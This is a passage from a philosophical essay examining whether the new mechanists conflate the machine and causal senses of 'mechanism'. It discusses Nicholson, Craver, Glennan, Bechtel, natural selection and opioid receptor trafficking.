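| Glennan, 1996 | Not required | Not required | Kept, through laws | Kept |
| Machamer and colleagues, 2000 | Weakened to organization | Suggested by organization | Weakened to regularity | Dropped |
| Glennan, 2002 | Not required | Not required | Kept within limits | Not stated |
| Woodward, 2002 | Weakened to organization | Not required | Kept within limits | Replaced by modularity |
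| Bechtel and Abrahamsen, 2005 | Kept | Suggested by "component operations" | Dropped | Dropped |
| Minimal mechanism | Weakened to organization | Suggested by organization | Dropped | Dropped |

None of the definitions explicitly requires the parts to have different roles, although Arnon Levy treats this as half of what makes a system orderly. The minimal definition keeps little of the machine apart from organization, so how machine-like a mechanism must be depends largely on how strictly one reads "organization."

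### Mechanisms as causal pathways

In *Mechanisms, Then and Now*, Psillos and Ioannidis argue that even the minimal definition is too demanding. It raises questions about how entities differ from activities and activities from interactions, and scientists can find mechanisms without answering these questions. They propose a "truly minimal" mechanism, which is just a causal pathway described in the theoretical language of the relevant science.

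They argue that this is what scientists mean by the word. When pathologists talk about the mechanism of a disease, they mean the steps by which, say, a virus changes the body until the person is ill. Cytologists, developmental biologists, pathologists and molecular biologists all study apoptosis, a process by which cells die, and all call it a mechanism. Astrophysicists study the mechanism of star formation, which has no function unless "function" just means "effect". A definition that covers both dying cells and forming stars cannot require much more than a causal pathway.

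Psillos and Ioannidis also compare the new mechanists to Christiaan Huygens and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who objected that Isaac Newton had not explained how gravity works in terms of matter in motion. Newton replied that it was enough that gravity exists and acts according to the laws he had given. Psillos and Ioannidis think that the new mechanists similarly place unnecessary requirements on causal explanation. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since requiring "entities and activities" rules out far less than requiring matter in motion, as Huygens did. Psillos and Ioannidis acknowledge that the new mechanists base their requirements on scientific practice, whereas their seventeenth-century predecessors mostly argued from first principles.

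The demand for a causal pathway is older than the modern use of the word "mechanism". In *Mechanisms, Then and Now*, a later version of the argument, Ioannidis and Psillos (2022) trace it to the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle. Boyle said that a doctor who asks about a patient's strange symptoms learns very little from being told that a witch caused them, and that an inquisitive person wants to know "by what means, and after what manner, the phenomenon is produced". Ioannidis and Psillos accept answers in the terms of any science, whereas Boyle accepted only answers in terms of the size, shape and motion of bits of matter.

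Ioannidis and Psillos define a mechanism as a *described* pathway, but they hold that the pathways exist whether or not anyone describes them, so there were mechanisms before anyone described one. "Described" only specifies the vocabulary to use. They also say that mechanisms are processes, not systems. One can therefore give up every machine condition and still hold that mechanisms are things in the world. Nicholson, by contrast, takes causal mechanisms to be models.

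The definition includes little else, so much depends on what counts as causal. Phil Dowe holds that causes pass on conserved quantities such as energy or momentum. This works for colliding billiard balls but not for many biological mechanisms. For example, *E. coli* has genes for digesting lactose, which a protein called a repressor normally blocks. When lactose is present, a molecule that the cell makes from it binds to the repressor, which then comes off the DNA. The lactose switches the genes on by disabling what kept them off, and need not pass any energy to them. Psillos and Ioannidis say that scientists identify causes by what makes a difference, whatever causation ultimately is. By that standard, lactose is a cause because adding it changes whether the genes are active.

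### Showing that a part belongs

Without the machine conditions, it is harder to tell where a mechanism ends. A clock has a case, and its gears have clear edges, but a causal process in a cell takes place among thousands of other molecules. Investigators need some way to tell the components of the mechanism from whatever else is nearby. Carl Craver's proposal, mutual manipulability, is the one that philosophers have discussed most. Something is a component in the mechanism for a system's behaviour if

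1. it is inside the system,
2. some intervention on it changes the system's behaviour, and
3. some intervention on the system's behaviour changes what it does.

These conditions are meant to be sufficient but not necessary. Craver himself discusses parts that seem to belong even though they do not meet all three.

Franklin-Hall considers a nerve cell that releases neurotransmitter at one end after exposure to neurotransmitter at the other. Exposure opens channels in the cell's membrane, because the neurotransmitter binds to them, and disabling the channels stops the release. The channels are therefore components of the mechanism. If exposure also made the nearby membrane vibrate slightly, with no further consequences, damping the vibration would not change what the cell releases, so the vibration would be a side effect and not a component.

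Stopping a person's heart would stop them reading aloud, but getting them to read aloud hardly affects their heartbeat. The heart keeps the reader alive but is not part of the mechanism of reading.

Franklin-Hall points out that "an intervention on a part" can mean two things. An experimenter can activate the part by changing its input, for example by exposing a channel to neurotransmitter, or can interfere with how the part responds, for example by altering the channel so that it no longer opens. It is less obvious what it means to intervene on the behaviour of the whole. If any method counts, the third condition is trivial, because one can always change the whole by changing the part. Franklin-Hall therefore takes it to mean setting the system's inputs so that it produces the behaviour of interest.

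A more serious objection is that it may be impossible to change a whole and its parts independently. On Woodward's theory, an ideal intervention on a cause changes the effect only through that cause. But the response of a nerve cell partly consists of its channels opening, so making the cell respond includes making the channels open, just as making a person's foot heavier includes making the person heavier. The foot's gain in weight is part of the person's gain and does not cause it. The channels also open before the cell has finished responding, so the complete response cannot open them. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter based their charge of incoherence on difficulties of this kind. Craver denies that wholes and their parts cause changes in each other, yet he tests for components with interventions designed to reveal causes.

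In 2021 Craver, Glennan and Mark Povich proposed a repair, which they called causal betweenness. A component is something whose activity comes causally between the system's input and its output:

exposure to neurotransmitter → channels open → cell releases neurotransmitter

These events are distinct and happen one after another, so ordinary interventions can show whether one causes the next. Exposing the cell to neurotransmitter tests the first arrow, and activating or disabling the channels tests the second. Neither experiment requires a whole to act on its own part. On this view, betweenness makes something a component, and mutual manipulability provides evidence of betweenness.

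This answers the objection, but researchers can still misread the evidence. Pressing a car's accelerator warms the engine, and heating the engine with a blowtorch would eventually affect the car's speed. Both causal relations are real, but pressing the accelerator does not speed up the car by warming the engine. To find that out, someone would have to keep the engine's temperature constant and check whether pressing the accelerator still speeds up the car. Similarly, researchers who want to show that a component lies on the pathway should check that blocking it also blocks the effect of the input.

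Franklin-Hall raises a different problem, about how to divide a system into parts. Suppose someone divides the nerve cell into four equal lengths. Exposure to neurotransmitter changes the first quarter, which changes the second, and so on until the last quarter releases neurotransmitter. Each quarter meets Craver's conditions and comes causally between the input and the output. Yet no neuroscientist would explain the cell this way. Machamer and colleagues suggest using the parts a field already regards as unproblematic, but Franklin-Hall objects that this describes what scientists do without explaining why they are right.

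The machine sense deals with the quarters better because it requires parts to have distinct roles. The middle two quarters do much the same job, and dividing the cell this way hides the different roles of its receptors, channels and neurotransmitter vesicles. Anyone who rejects the quarters for these reasons is relying on the machine sense. An experiment can show that something lies on a causal pathway without showing that it is a sensible unit for explaining the system.

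### Natural selection as a hard case

Suppose birds hunt a population of dark and light beetles on dark soil. The light beetles are easier to see, so fewer survive to breed. Because offspring resemble their parents, the next generation contains a larger share of dark beetles. Biologists routinely call this process, natural selection, a mechanism, and it is clearly causal. In 2005 Robert Skipper and Roberta Millstein argued that it fits neither Glennan's definition nor that of Machamer, Darden and Craver.

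One difficulty is that the parts change during the process. The beetles are born and die, and the birds may come and go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that Glennan's requirement that parts be robust enough to study elsewhere is perhaps too strong for such short-lived parts.

Chance also affects the outcome of selection. Suppose that each dark beetle has a 60% chance of surviving to breed and each light beetle a 50% chance. If there are ten of each, more light beetles than dark ones will survive about a quarter of the time. If there are a thousand of each, this will almost never happen. So whether selection works "regularly" depends partly on population size.

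Benjamin Barros replied in 2008 that natural selection is a stochastic mechanism, meaning one whose outcomes are only more or less probable. He described it both at the level of individuals, where beetles with different traits interact with their surroundings, and at the level of the population, where the proportions of the traits change. His answer about chance seems right, because Machamer and colleagues require only that a mechanism work in the same way for the most part, and the minimal definition does not mention regularity.

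Organization is harder to find. The beetles have no particular positions and meet the birds in no particular order. If someone shuffled them around on the same soil, the expected result would be the same, as it would for the molecules of a gas. But birds and beetles play different roles, and the stages have to come in a certain order. The birds must eat the light beetles before those beetles breed, or the next generation will not change.

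If an order of causal stages is enough for organization, natural selection has a mechanism on the minimal definition. But any causal process with intermediate steps has such an order, so the minimal definition would then differ little from Psillos and Ioannidis's. If organization means something stricter, such as parts that depend on their particular neighbours, natural selection is at best a doubtful case. Biologists seem to have little reason to care, since they can explain why the beetles became darker without settling this question.

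### Is the definition trivial?

Several philosophers, including John Dupré and Woodward, have objected that the new mechanists have removed so much from the idea of a mechanism that it has become trivial. Franklin-Hall argues that the new mechanists' accounts of explanation do not go beyond the slogan "some explanations show how things work".

The new mechanists reply by listing things that are not mechanisms. The list in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes

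- objects that are not doing anything,
- correlations,
- mere sequences in time, such as Wednesday following Tuesday,
- mere arrangements in space, such as a jigsaw puzzle,
- inferences and mathematical proofs,
- symmetries in physics,
- classifications such as the periodic table, and
- fundamental laws and fundamental causal relations.

This shows that not everything is a mechanism. But a critic could point out that most of these examples are not causal processes, so they do not show that "mechanism" means anything narrower than "causal process". The exception is a fundamental causal relation, which is causal but has no mechanism because nothing further explains how it works. The new mechanists seem to disagree here with Ioannidis and Psillos, who say that a mechanism connects any two causally connected events. If gravity were fundamental, the new mechanists would say that it has no mechanism,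 whereas Ioannidis and Psillos would presumably have to count a pathway with no intermediate steps as a mechanism.

The new mechanists also say that organization distinguishes mechanisms from aggregates. This criterion would rule out some causal processes, but they do not apply it consistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws this distinction and also says that constitutive explanations describe an underlying mechanism. Yet its example of such an explanation is the expansion of a balloon, whose gas molecules are almost a pure aggregate.

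A better reply is that even the broad definitions require an account of *how* something happens. Saying that a powder has a hallucinogenic power does not explain why it causes hallucinations, because this only redescribes what the powder does. Someone can also identify a real cause without giving a mechanism. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is true and useful, and it partly explains why a particular smoker fell ill, but it leaves out the steps between the smoke and the tumour. Giving a mechanism in the causal sense means describing at least some such steps.

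Psillos and Ioannidis see the breadth of their definition as an advantage. They quote Robert Brandon, a philosopher of biology, who says that a mechanism is "any describable causal process" and that nobody can tell in advance which mechanisms science will discover. A narrower definition could discourage researchers from looking for processes that do not fit it. This is a good reason for scientists not to restrict the word, but with such a broad definition, they say very little when they say only that a phenomenon has a mechanism.

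Lindley Darden distinguishes a mechanism schema, an abstract description whose details can be filled in, from a mechanism sketch, which has gaps that nobody can yet fill. "DNA → RNA → protein" is a schema, because biologists can explain in detail what each arrow stands for. In a sketch, words such as "activates" or "inhibits" often conceal the gaps. A report that one protein activates another may be correct and well supported, but if nobody yet knows what the first protein does to the second, the report identifies a cause without describing the mechanism.

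## The charge that the two senses are conflated

Nicholson does not accuse the new mechanists of believing that organisms are machines. He points out that Craver, Darden and Bechtel all reject central tenets of mechanicism. His charge is that they took over a word that used to mean machinery and kept part of its old meaning without noticing, so that they now picture the causes of a phenomenon as a separate piece of equipment inside the organism. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

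1. Most biologists today use "mechanism" in the causal sense.
2. The new mechanists say that they are analysing how biologists use the word.
3. Yet they treat causal mechanisms as real, self-standing systems inside organisms.
4. That status belongs to machine mechanisms, and the new mechanists have transferred it by mistake.
5. Causal mechanisms are therefore better understood as models that biologists make in order to explain things.

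### What biologists mean by the word

Biologists apply the word "mechanism" widely, including in ways that don't suggest a machine. Nicholson quotes the historian Garland Allen, who observed that it can refer to a single chemical event, in which part of an enzyme attacks a bond in another molecule, or to a whole category of cell signals that involve the same enzyme.

Lauren Ross gives some reason to doubt that the causal sense is as dominant as Nicholson thinks. As Hochstein reports, Ross notes that biologists have another word, "pathway", for a sequence of causal steps, as in "metabolic pathway" or "cell-signalling pathway". Someone who describes a pathway traces what leads to what and deliberately leaves out most of the detail. Ross thinks biologists speak of a mechanism when they "drill down" to a system's parts, where these are and how they interact. If so, many biologists use "mechanism"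 for something between Nicholson's two senses. Examples of this use and of the causal one are easy to find, and only a count would show which is more common.

Darden has said that the new mechanists try to characterize mechanisms "in a manner faithful to biologists' own usages", so Nicholson is right about Darden's aims. He is less right about Glennan, who wanted to answer David Hume's question about what connects a cause to its effect.

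Hochstein offers the new mechanists a different defence, which separates how scientists use the concept of a mechanism from what the systems they study are like. On his reading, when new mechanists deny that mechanisms are machines, they are describing the systems, based on what scientists have found out, so a survey of biologists' vocabulary could not refute them. But a philosopher who takes this line cannot then give much weight to how often biologists use the word "mechanism", which was the starting point for Machamer, Darden and Craver.

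### The evidence against Glennan, Bechtel and Craver

The new mechanists clearly treat mechanisms as real. Franklin-Hall finds that their definitions differ more in wording than in content, and that all of them describe a physical system with organized parts. Nicholson also has to show that the new mechanists treat mechanisms as real because they are still thinking of machines.

Nicholson's clearest example comes from another philosopher, Paul Thagard. In 1998 Thagard noticed that medical researchers often explain diseases by mechanisms, and defined a mechanism as "a system of parts that operate or interact like those of a machine". The researchers were using the word to talk about causes, but Thagard's definition describes machinery. Nicholson thinks philosophers routinely conflated the two senses in this way until Machamer, Darden and Craver published their account in 2000.

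Among the new mechanists, Nicholson's charge has the most evidence in Glennan's case. Glennan framed his 1996 definition for systems "analogous to machines" and wrote that the seventeenth-century mechanical philosophers had largely inspired his account. In 2002 he took the laws out of his definition but still gave cells and whole organisms as prime examples of mechanisms. A biologist who uses the causal sense asks for the mechanism *of* something, such as cell division. It makes little sense to ask for the causal mechanism of an entire cell, but a person who thinks of the cell as a machine can call it a mechanism. The examples also fit poorly with Glennan's own principle that nobody can identify a mechanism without saying what it does.

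Still, this is better evidence that Glennan used the machine sense than that he confused it with the causal one. Nicholson himself says that Glennan was mainly interested in causation, not scientific practice. The evidence also predates Glennan's 2017 book, which Hochstein lists among the works that deny that mechanisms are machines.

Nicholson objects to Bechtel's shifting use of "mechanistic" and to his history of biology. In 1993 Bechtel and Richardson wrote about explanations that treat systems as machine-like, and began by characterizing machines. In later work, Nicholson says, Bechtel calls an explanation "mechanistic" whenever it features a mechanism, in any sense of "mechanism". Bechtel also traces the appeal to mechanisms back through Descartes to the Greek atomists of the fifth century BCE, and complains that critics of mechanistic biology wrongly equate mechanisms with machines.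 Nicholson answers that the critics understood their opponents correctly, because Descartes and Loeb meant machines when they spoke of mechanisms.

This is a good objection to Bechtel's history but a weaker one to his account of present-day explanation. A philosopher can misread Loeb and still correctly describe how biologists explain ATP synthesis. Bechtel's complaint about the critics also shows that he had already distinguished mechanisms from machines. A few years later, he and Levy used the bacterial clock, whose parts keep changing partners, to show how unlike a machine a mechanism can be.

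Nicholson's evidence is weakest against Craver. He quotes a 2005 introduction in which Craver and Darden say that one might tell "a triumphal story of the success of mechanism" over vitalism, and add that every journal in biology now contains appeals to the mechanism for one thing or another. "Mechanism" means the doctrine that living things are machines in the first sentence, and causes in the second. Because they join the two sentences with "Indeed", the second reads as evidence for the first. This is a slip, but it occurs in a single passage, and it confuses causes with a doctrine, not with machine mechanisms.

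Nicholson also cites Craver's remark that research moves along a "sketch-schema-mechanism axis". Sketches and schemas are descriptions, so the end of the axis should be a description too. Nicholson takes this as a tacit admission that mechanisms are models, but "mechanism" here could equally be shorthand for "a full description of the mechanism". Either way, the remark doesn't clearly distinguish a thing from its description, and it has nothing to do with machines. Nicholson's third complaint is that Craver writes of mechanisms healing their own parts, when it is organisms that do this.

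On the other side, Nicholson acknowledges that Craver and Darden have both explicitly distinguished mechanisms from machines more than once. Craver has also written that mechanisms often cross the boundaries between compartments and may be "spatially quite distributed", which hardly describes a self-standing piece of machinery. With James Tabery and Phyllis Illari, he wrote the entry on mechanisms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the 2024 revision they list several things that mechanisms are not:

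- Mechanisms need not be machines. People design machines for a purpose and can switch them off, whereas a mechanism is how something works.
- Mechanisms need not be localized. Investigators often begin by assuming that they are, and sometimes have to give up the assumption.
- Mechanisms do not necessarily come prepackaged in nature. Their boundaries depend on what is relevant to the phenomenon.
- Mechanisms are not just fictions or metaphors. A scientist who says that cells have a mechanism for making proteins means that there really are organized parts that make them.

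These denials are good evidence of what the new mechanists believe. But Nicholson says the confusion is inadvertent, and people can sincerely deny an assumption while relying on it. A better test is whether the new mechanists have any reason, independent of thinking of machines, to call mechanisms real.

### Causes can be real without machines

A flu epidemic spreads through a city by a chain of infections. The chain has no fixed layout and the people in it have no special roles, but the infections happen whether or not an epidemiologist traces them. Someone who believes that causes are real can say that any causal process happens whether or not anyone traces it, and can call that process a mechanism. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, roughly all that remains of the mechanistic ideal after several centuries of change is the idea that scientists explain things by finding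 their place in the world's causal structure. This means looking back to their causes and inward to the organized capacities of their parts. Ioannidis and Psillos likewise treat causal pathways as real without appealing to machines.

The history of the word might explain how philosophers came to think of mechanisms as real, but it would not show that they are wrong. And Nicholson does not deny that the causal processes behind his models are real.

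His premise is more plausible if we distinguish being real from being self-standing. A clock has its own boundary, so someone can carry it to another room and it will keep running. An epidemic has no such boundary, and where it begins and ends depends partly on how epidemiologists define it. If new mechanists assume that every mechanism has its own boundary, they may well have taken this idea from machines. We then need to ask what follows when investigators set the boundaries themselves.

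### The opioid receptor and its boundaries

Nicholson's main example is a diagram that he adapted from a 2007 paper by Bie and Pan. It concerns the delta-opioid receptor, a protein through which opioids relieve pain. The receptor has to be in the cell's outer membrane to respond to opioids outside the cell, and prolonged pain causes cells to move more of these receptors there. The diagram explains how, with ten numbered labels on an outline of a cell:

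- Removal from the surface (1–4). A molecule that activates the receptor binds to it, and an enzyme called GRK adds phosphate to the receptor. The receptor then binds to two other proteins, AP-2 and arrestin, and the cell takes it in by folding a patch of membrane inwards.
- Sorting (5–6). The cell either sends the receptor back to the surface or breaks it down in a compartment called a lysosome.
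- Supply (7–9). The cell makes new receptors in the endoplasmic reticulum, passes them through the Golgi network, and keeps the mature ones in small sacs called vesicles.
- Trigger (10). Chronic pain stimulation activates receptors and raises the level of calcium in the cell, which causes delta-opioid receptors to move to the membrane.

The diagram leaves out almost everything else in the cell. The cell also has to supply energy and keep its membranes intact for any of this to happen, but Bie and Pan can take that for granted.

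Nicholson argues that the question the researchers asked determines the mechanism's boundaries in both time and space. The receptor's life is continuous, but the diagram divides it into stages. The numbering starts when something binds to a receptor at the surface, even though the cell must already have made that receptor by steps 7 to 9. The process is largely a cycle, so the numbering could have started elsewhere. The diagram also includes only what is relevant to the movement of receptors to the membrane. If a pharmacologist asked instead how a cell loses receptors after a drug binds to them, the answer could start at the same place but stop at the lysosome and leave out calcium and stored receptors. Each such question, Nicholson says, picks out a different but partly overlapping set of features. He concludes that what biologists call the mechanism is an idealized cross-section of the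 organism. It is useful because it lets them predict what will happen if they intervene at any of the stages.

He also cites his opponents in support. Machamer, Darden and Craver call a mechanism's starting and finishing conditions "idealized states". Darden says that investigators choose them "more or less arbitrarily", and Craver says that a mechanism's boundaries depend on a prior decision about what is relevant.

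The new mechanists accept all this but not the conclusion. Craver, Tabery and Illari combine the two ideas in a position they call perspectival realism. Which phenomenon to explain depends on people's interests, although the phenomenon has to exist. Once someone has chosen it, what is relevant to it is a matter of fact. For example, an experimenter could prevent the rise in calcium and see whether the receptors still reach the surface, and the result would not depend on why the experimenter wanted to know.

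Oleksowicz (2023), in *Ontic or epistemic conception of explanation*, takes a similar view. He agrees with Nicholson that the context of an explanation determines how investigators pick out a mechanism and how much detail they include, but holds that this is compatible with objectivity. For example, arteries and veins belong to the cardiovascular system and are also involved in respiration, but appearing in two explanations does not make them less real.

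This reply seems right. The calcium, the enzyme and the receptor behave the same way whichever question someone asks, so causal mechanisms are not *merely* models just because their boundaries depend on our interests. But accepting the reply means conceding quite a lot to Nicholson. It makes no sense to ask how many mechanisms a cell contains until someone has said which phenomena to explain, and two biologists can draw the boundaries differently without either being mistaken. The diagram of receptor trafficking does not show a mechanism that the cell contains in the way that it contains a ribosome.

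Some boundaries also depend more on how the world is organized than others do. Craver, Tabery and Illari point to Simon's nearly decomposable systems. Researchers can ignore the divisions between subsystems, but they will then struggle to find simple generalizations about how the parts fit together.

### The argument from breadth

Nicholson treats causal mechanisms as models mainly because, he argues, no definition of mechanisms as things in the world can cover everything that biologists call a mechanism. Any definition that is concrete about what mechanisms consist of will leave some of them out, and one broad enough to include them all will be uninformative.

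Nicholson illustrates the charge with the dispute over natural selection. Glennan concluded in 2005 that "there is no such thing as the mechanism of natural selection", although evolutionary biologists constantly refer to one. Craver and Darden considered broadening the definition. Barros offered several definitions, one of which fits natural selection, but having several gives up the aim of a single account for all of biology. Nicholson says that the difficulty disappears if a mechanism is an explanation, since explanations can be about anything.

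It may not disappear. Every correct step-by-step explanation of the kind Nicholson has in mind describes a process. Someone could define the mechanism as that process and cover exactly the same cases, which is more or less what Ioannidis and Psillos do. If their definition is too broad to be informative, Nicholson's must be too.

Hochstein doubts that breadth is much of a problem. Nearly everything changes over time and is therefore a dynamical system. This does not make dynamical explanations empty, because most sets of equations will not fit a given system. Similarly, if everything turned out to be a mechanism, scientists would still have to find out which description of each mechanism was correct.

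Nicholson considers the objection that biologists often use "mechanism" for a process itself, not only for an explanation of it. He replies that the word is a leftover from mechanicism, so this usage does not show that mechanisms are real. He thinks philosophers should ask what role the term plays in scientific reasoning instead of listing examples of its use. But he also says that the test of a philosophical account of "mechanism" is how well it captures scientists' use of the term, and he uses this test to reject Glennan's view of natural selection. It is hard to see why scientists' usage should count against Glennan's view but not against Nicholson's own.

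Organic chemistry gives Nicholson better support. Jeffry Ramsey found in 2008 that organic chemists "take mechanisms to be explanations". A textbook that Ramsey cites defines a mechanism as "a specification" that uses a sequence of elementary steps to describe the detailed process by which a chemical change occurs. So at least some scientists use the word as Nicholson recommends. But the process these chemists specify is presumably one they think takes place.

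### The older dispute about explanation

Nicholson's terms "ontic" and "epistemic" come from a longer dispute about explanation, during which their meanings have changed. Oleksowicz traces the ontic conception to the philosopher Alberto Coffa, who held that whatever brought an event about explains it. Salmon took up the idea and contrasted it with an epistemic conception, by which he mainly meant Hempel's covering-law model. At that stage, the choice was between causes and logical derivations. Salmon wavered over whether explanations are things in the world or reports of them.

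Both sides now consist largely of new mechanists, and both reject Hempel's view, but they disagree about whether mechanisms themselves explain anything. Craver's example is a car crash that happened because the brake line was cut and the driver was drunk. People would ordinarily say that these facts explain the crash, even if no investigator ever writes them down.

Bechtel objects that "mechanisms do not explain themselves". He and Abrahamsen also argue from error. Someone who gives an incorrect mechanistic explanation has still appealed to a mechanism, but that mechanism does not exist in nature, so the explanation must consist of a representation of it. They think that correct explanations also consist of representations.

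Craver can accept that some explanations are incorrect, because he distinguishes several "modes" of explanation. In the ontic mode, the cut brake line explains the crash. In the textual mode, the investigator's report explains it, and may be wrong. In the communicative mode, the investigator explains it to the driver's family. Craver gives priority to the ontic mode because it supplies the standard for judging the others. For example, calling a model idealized implies that it departs from something real.

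Oleksowicz replies that everyone thinks explanations are about the world and depend on how it is, so this does not favour the ontic conception in particular. It also does not explain how a model containing falsehoods can help people understand anything. James Clerk Maxwell, for instance, used a fictional model of vortices in his work on light and electromagnetism.

Glennan's position supports Hochstein's suspicion that the dispute is mostly about terminology. Philosophers usually count him as a defender of the ontic conception, but he calls explanations "descriptions of features of a mind-independent reality", and Bechtel could say the same. Since about 2013 the debate has moved on to what makes a mechanistic explanation good. Illari argues that a good one must both describe the causal structure that produces the phenomenon and be understandable to people. Lena Kästner and Philipp Haueis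 add that these two constraints guide research at different points. The causal structure limits which mechanisms researchers can propose, and considering what is intelligible helps them when a finding conflicts with their best model.

Neither side of this dispute supports Nicholson's conclusion. He argues that when scientists ask for the mechanism of a phenomenon, "mechanism" refers to what does the explaining, and so a mechanism must be an explanation. Craver would agree that the mechanism does the explaining, but would say that it is a thing in the world. Bechtel would say that a *representation* of the mechanism does the explaining, although he too regards mechanisms as real. Nicholson's view requires combining Bechtel's idea that only representations explain with Craver's idea that mechanisms explain, but Craver rejects the first idea and Bechtel rejects the second.

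### Two claims that come apart

Nicholson presents two claims together in his paper. One is that philosophers confuse the machine sense of "mechanism" with the causal sense, and the other is that causal mechanisms are only models.

A person can consistently accept the first and reject the second. A philosopher could agree with Nicholson about Thagard's definition, Glennan's cells and Bechtel's history, and stop using language that suggests machines when writing about causes. The same philosopher could still say that opioid receptors moved to the surface of cells long before anyone drew a diagram of the process, and that "the mechanism" refers to what happened in those cells.

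The confusion claim concerns which of two senses someone has in mind, and the models claim concerns whether the word refers to a thing or to a representation. These questions are independent, and philosophers have taken up all four combinations:

| | Things in the world | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Machine sense | The ring and shaft of ATP synthase | Natural selection, represented as if it were a machine |
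| Causal sense | The pathways of Ioannidis and Psillos | Nicholson's step-by-step explanations |

The least familiar combination is the machine sense applied to models. Levy discusses a paper by Matthewson and Calcott, who take mechanisms to be objects with well-defined, localizable parts. They suggest that biologists might usefully represent natural selection as such a mechanism, even if it is not one. On Ruse's account, Darwin's machine metaphors worked similarly. Someone who uses the machine sense is therefore not always talking about a real machine, which further weakens Nicholson's premise that this sense in particular refers to things that really exist.

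The two claims also need different evidence. To show that philosophers confuse the senses, Nicholson has to quote them. His quotations are convincing for Thagard, fairly good for the early Glennan and for Bechtel's history, and weak for Craver. Quotations cannot show that causal mechanisms are only models, because philosophers might be confused about something real. That claim rests on the arguments about boundaries and breadth, and neither establishes it.

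### Other ways of dividing the field

Others had distinguished senses of "mechanism" before Nicholson. In 2005 Ruse distinguished a specific sense (machines) from a general one (causes), and Allen distinguished a philosophical sense (the doctrine) from an explanatory one (causes). Nicholson combined the two schemes to get three senses. He also proposed calling explanations by causal mechanisms "mechanismic", a word some social scientists already used, and keeping "mechanistic" for machines. Most philosophers of science still use "mechanistic" for both.

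Jaakko Kuorikoski proposed a compromise in 2009, which Nicholson describes in a footnote. He distinguished two concepts of mechanism. One refers to things in the world and applies to causal systems with components, such as those in cell biology. The other is epistemic and applies to abstract forms of interaction, such as natural selection. An abstract form can recur in very different materials. For example, scientists borrowed the idea of selection from evolutionary theory to understand how the immune system works.

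Kuorikoski's division differs from the one between machines and causes, since many systems in cell biology have components but are not much like machines. But it allows the movement of opioid receptors to be a real mechanism without requiring natural selection to have the same kind of parts. Nicholson is sympathetic but thinks that the problems with treating mechanisms as things remain even in cell biology, and that the epistemic reading can cover both cases.

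In 2013 Levy divided the field by what philosophers claim about mechanisms and not by what the word means. He distinguishes three claims:

- Causes are connected to their effects by underlying mechanisms.
- To explain a phenomenon, one must describe the underlying parts and their organization.
- For some phenomena, methods such as decomposition and localization work best.

Levy calls the first claim "Causal Mechanism", a confusing name here because the claim is a theory of causation, not Nicholson's causal sense of "mechanism". He notes some similarity between his scheme and Nicholson's, and describes Nicholson's as more historical and more polemical.

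Only the claim about methods depends on systems being machine-like. Bechtel and Richardson therefore had good reason to talk about machines in 1993, when they were writing about the methods of decomposition and localization. A philosopher can compare systems to machines in that context without implying that everything with a mechanism is like a machine. Levy partly supports Nicholson's complaint, though, because he thinks philosophers have caused considerable confusion by failing to separate the claim about methods from the claim about explanation.

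Levy's scheme also clarifies what is at stake in the debate over natural selection. For the claim about causation, philosophers will at most have to reword their definitions, because anyone who accepts that selection is a causal process will expect interacting constituents to underlie it. The claim about explanation is at greater risk, since Michael Strevens has argued that the best explanation of some cases of selection is statistical and concerns the whole population, even if every individual birth and death has a deterministic cause. The claim about methods raises the practical question of whether it helps biologists to study a population as if its members had separate roles.

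Andersen's *A field guide to mechanisms* distinguishes five senses of the word, two of which bear on Nicholson's charge. In the first, mechanisms are what scientists look for when they investigate regular phenomena. They recur, so researchers can experiment on them repeatedly, and philosophers can describe them without deciding what causation is. In the second, mechanisms make up the whole world in layers, and any causal chain counts as one, even if it could happen only once.

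Glennan moves from the first of these to the second by dropping the requirement of regularity, so that a unique historical event can also have a mechanism. Andersen objects that mechanisms then lose much of what made them useful for describing science, since nobody can repeat an experiment on something that happens once. She thinks Glennan has moved from the study of science to metaphysics, whereas Nicholson thinks he has confused causes with machines. Glennan's stated interest in causation fits Andersen's description at least as well as Nicholson's.

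Hochstein separates mechanisms in the world, representations of them, and mechanistic explanations, which answer questions about why something happens. He uses this distinction to criticize David Kaplan and Craver, who held that a model explains more if more of its variables correspond to relevant features of the mechanism. Hochstein agrees that scientists can explain a phenomenon better if they know more about its mechanism. But they may need several models, each of which distorts the mechanism in a different way, so it does not follow that each model should include more detail.

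Hochstein's scheme would have helped with Craver's "sketch-schema-mechanism axis", which mixes representations with the thing they represent, but not with Thagard's definition. Someone can distinguish a disease process from every model of it and still assume, without evidence, that the process works like a machine.

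## What the conflation costs in explaining living things

Mixing up two senses of a word does little harm unless it leads people to false conclusions. Someone who learns that a process in a cell has a mechanism, in the causal sense, learns that it happens through certain steps. Someone who pictures a machine may go on to infer that

- its parts work independently of the rest of the organism,
- its organization needs no explanation,
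- its function is fixed, like a tool's, and
- people can take it apart and re-engineer it.

All of these are roughly true of a clock, but none follows from the existence of a causal mechanism. Nicholson accuses the new mechanists of neglecting what the whole organism contributes to function and organization, and in later papers he argues that biologists make similar mistakes about organisms and cells.

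A person can also make these mistakes without being confused about a word. Monod said outright that the cell is a machine, and if he was wrong, his mistake was about cells. The conflation causes the mistake only when someone slides from a claim about causes to one about machinery.

### Parts that depend on the whole

Gears exist before a clockmaker puts them into a clock and keep their shape if someone takes them out. Nicholson (2013) argues in *Organisms* that an organism's parts are different because they produce, repair and replace one another.

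One of his examples is a 1940s experiment in which the embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser suppressed early cell divisions in newt embryos, giving them extra sets of chromosomes and fewer, larger cells. In cross-section, a kidney duct was a ring of five to eight cells in embryos with one set of chromosomes, three to five in embryos with two sets, and one to three in embryos with five sets. Yet the duct's size and thickness stayed the same. By contrast, a bricklayer who followed a plan brick by brick with larger bricks would build a larger chimney.

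This is good evidence that newt cells do not each follow a fixed plan regardless of their neighbours. Nicholson concludes that the whole organism determines the structure of its parts, and that explaining organisms by their parts therefore has only limited success. But the duct could stay the same size because cells respond to one another, for instance if they stop dividing once the ring closes. That would be a causal mechanism with interacting parts, although nobody could discover it by studying one cell on its own.

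The brain provides another example. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein found that soldiers with brain injuries could recover vital functions by withdrawing to a narrower range of activities. The mathematician John von Neumann observed that if someone locates a function in one part of the brain and removes that part, the brain may reorganize and perform the function again. An experimenter who saw the function return might wrongly conclude that the removed part had never contributed to it.

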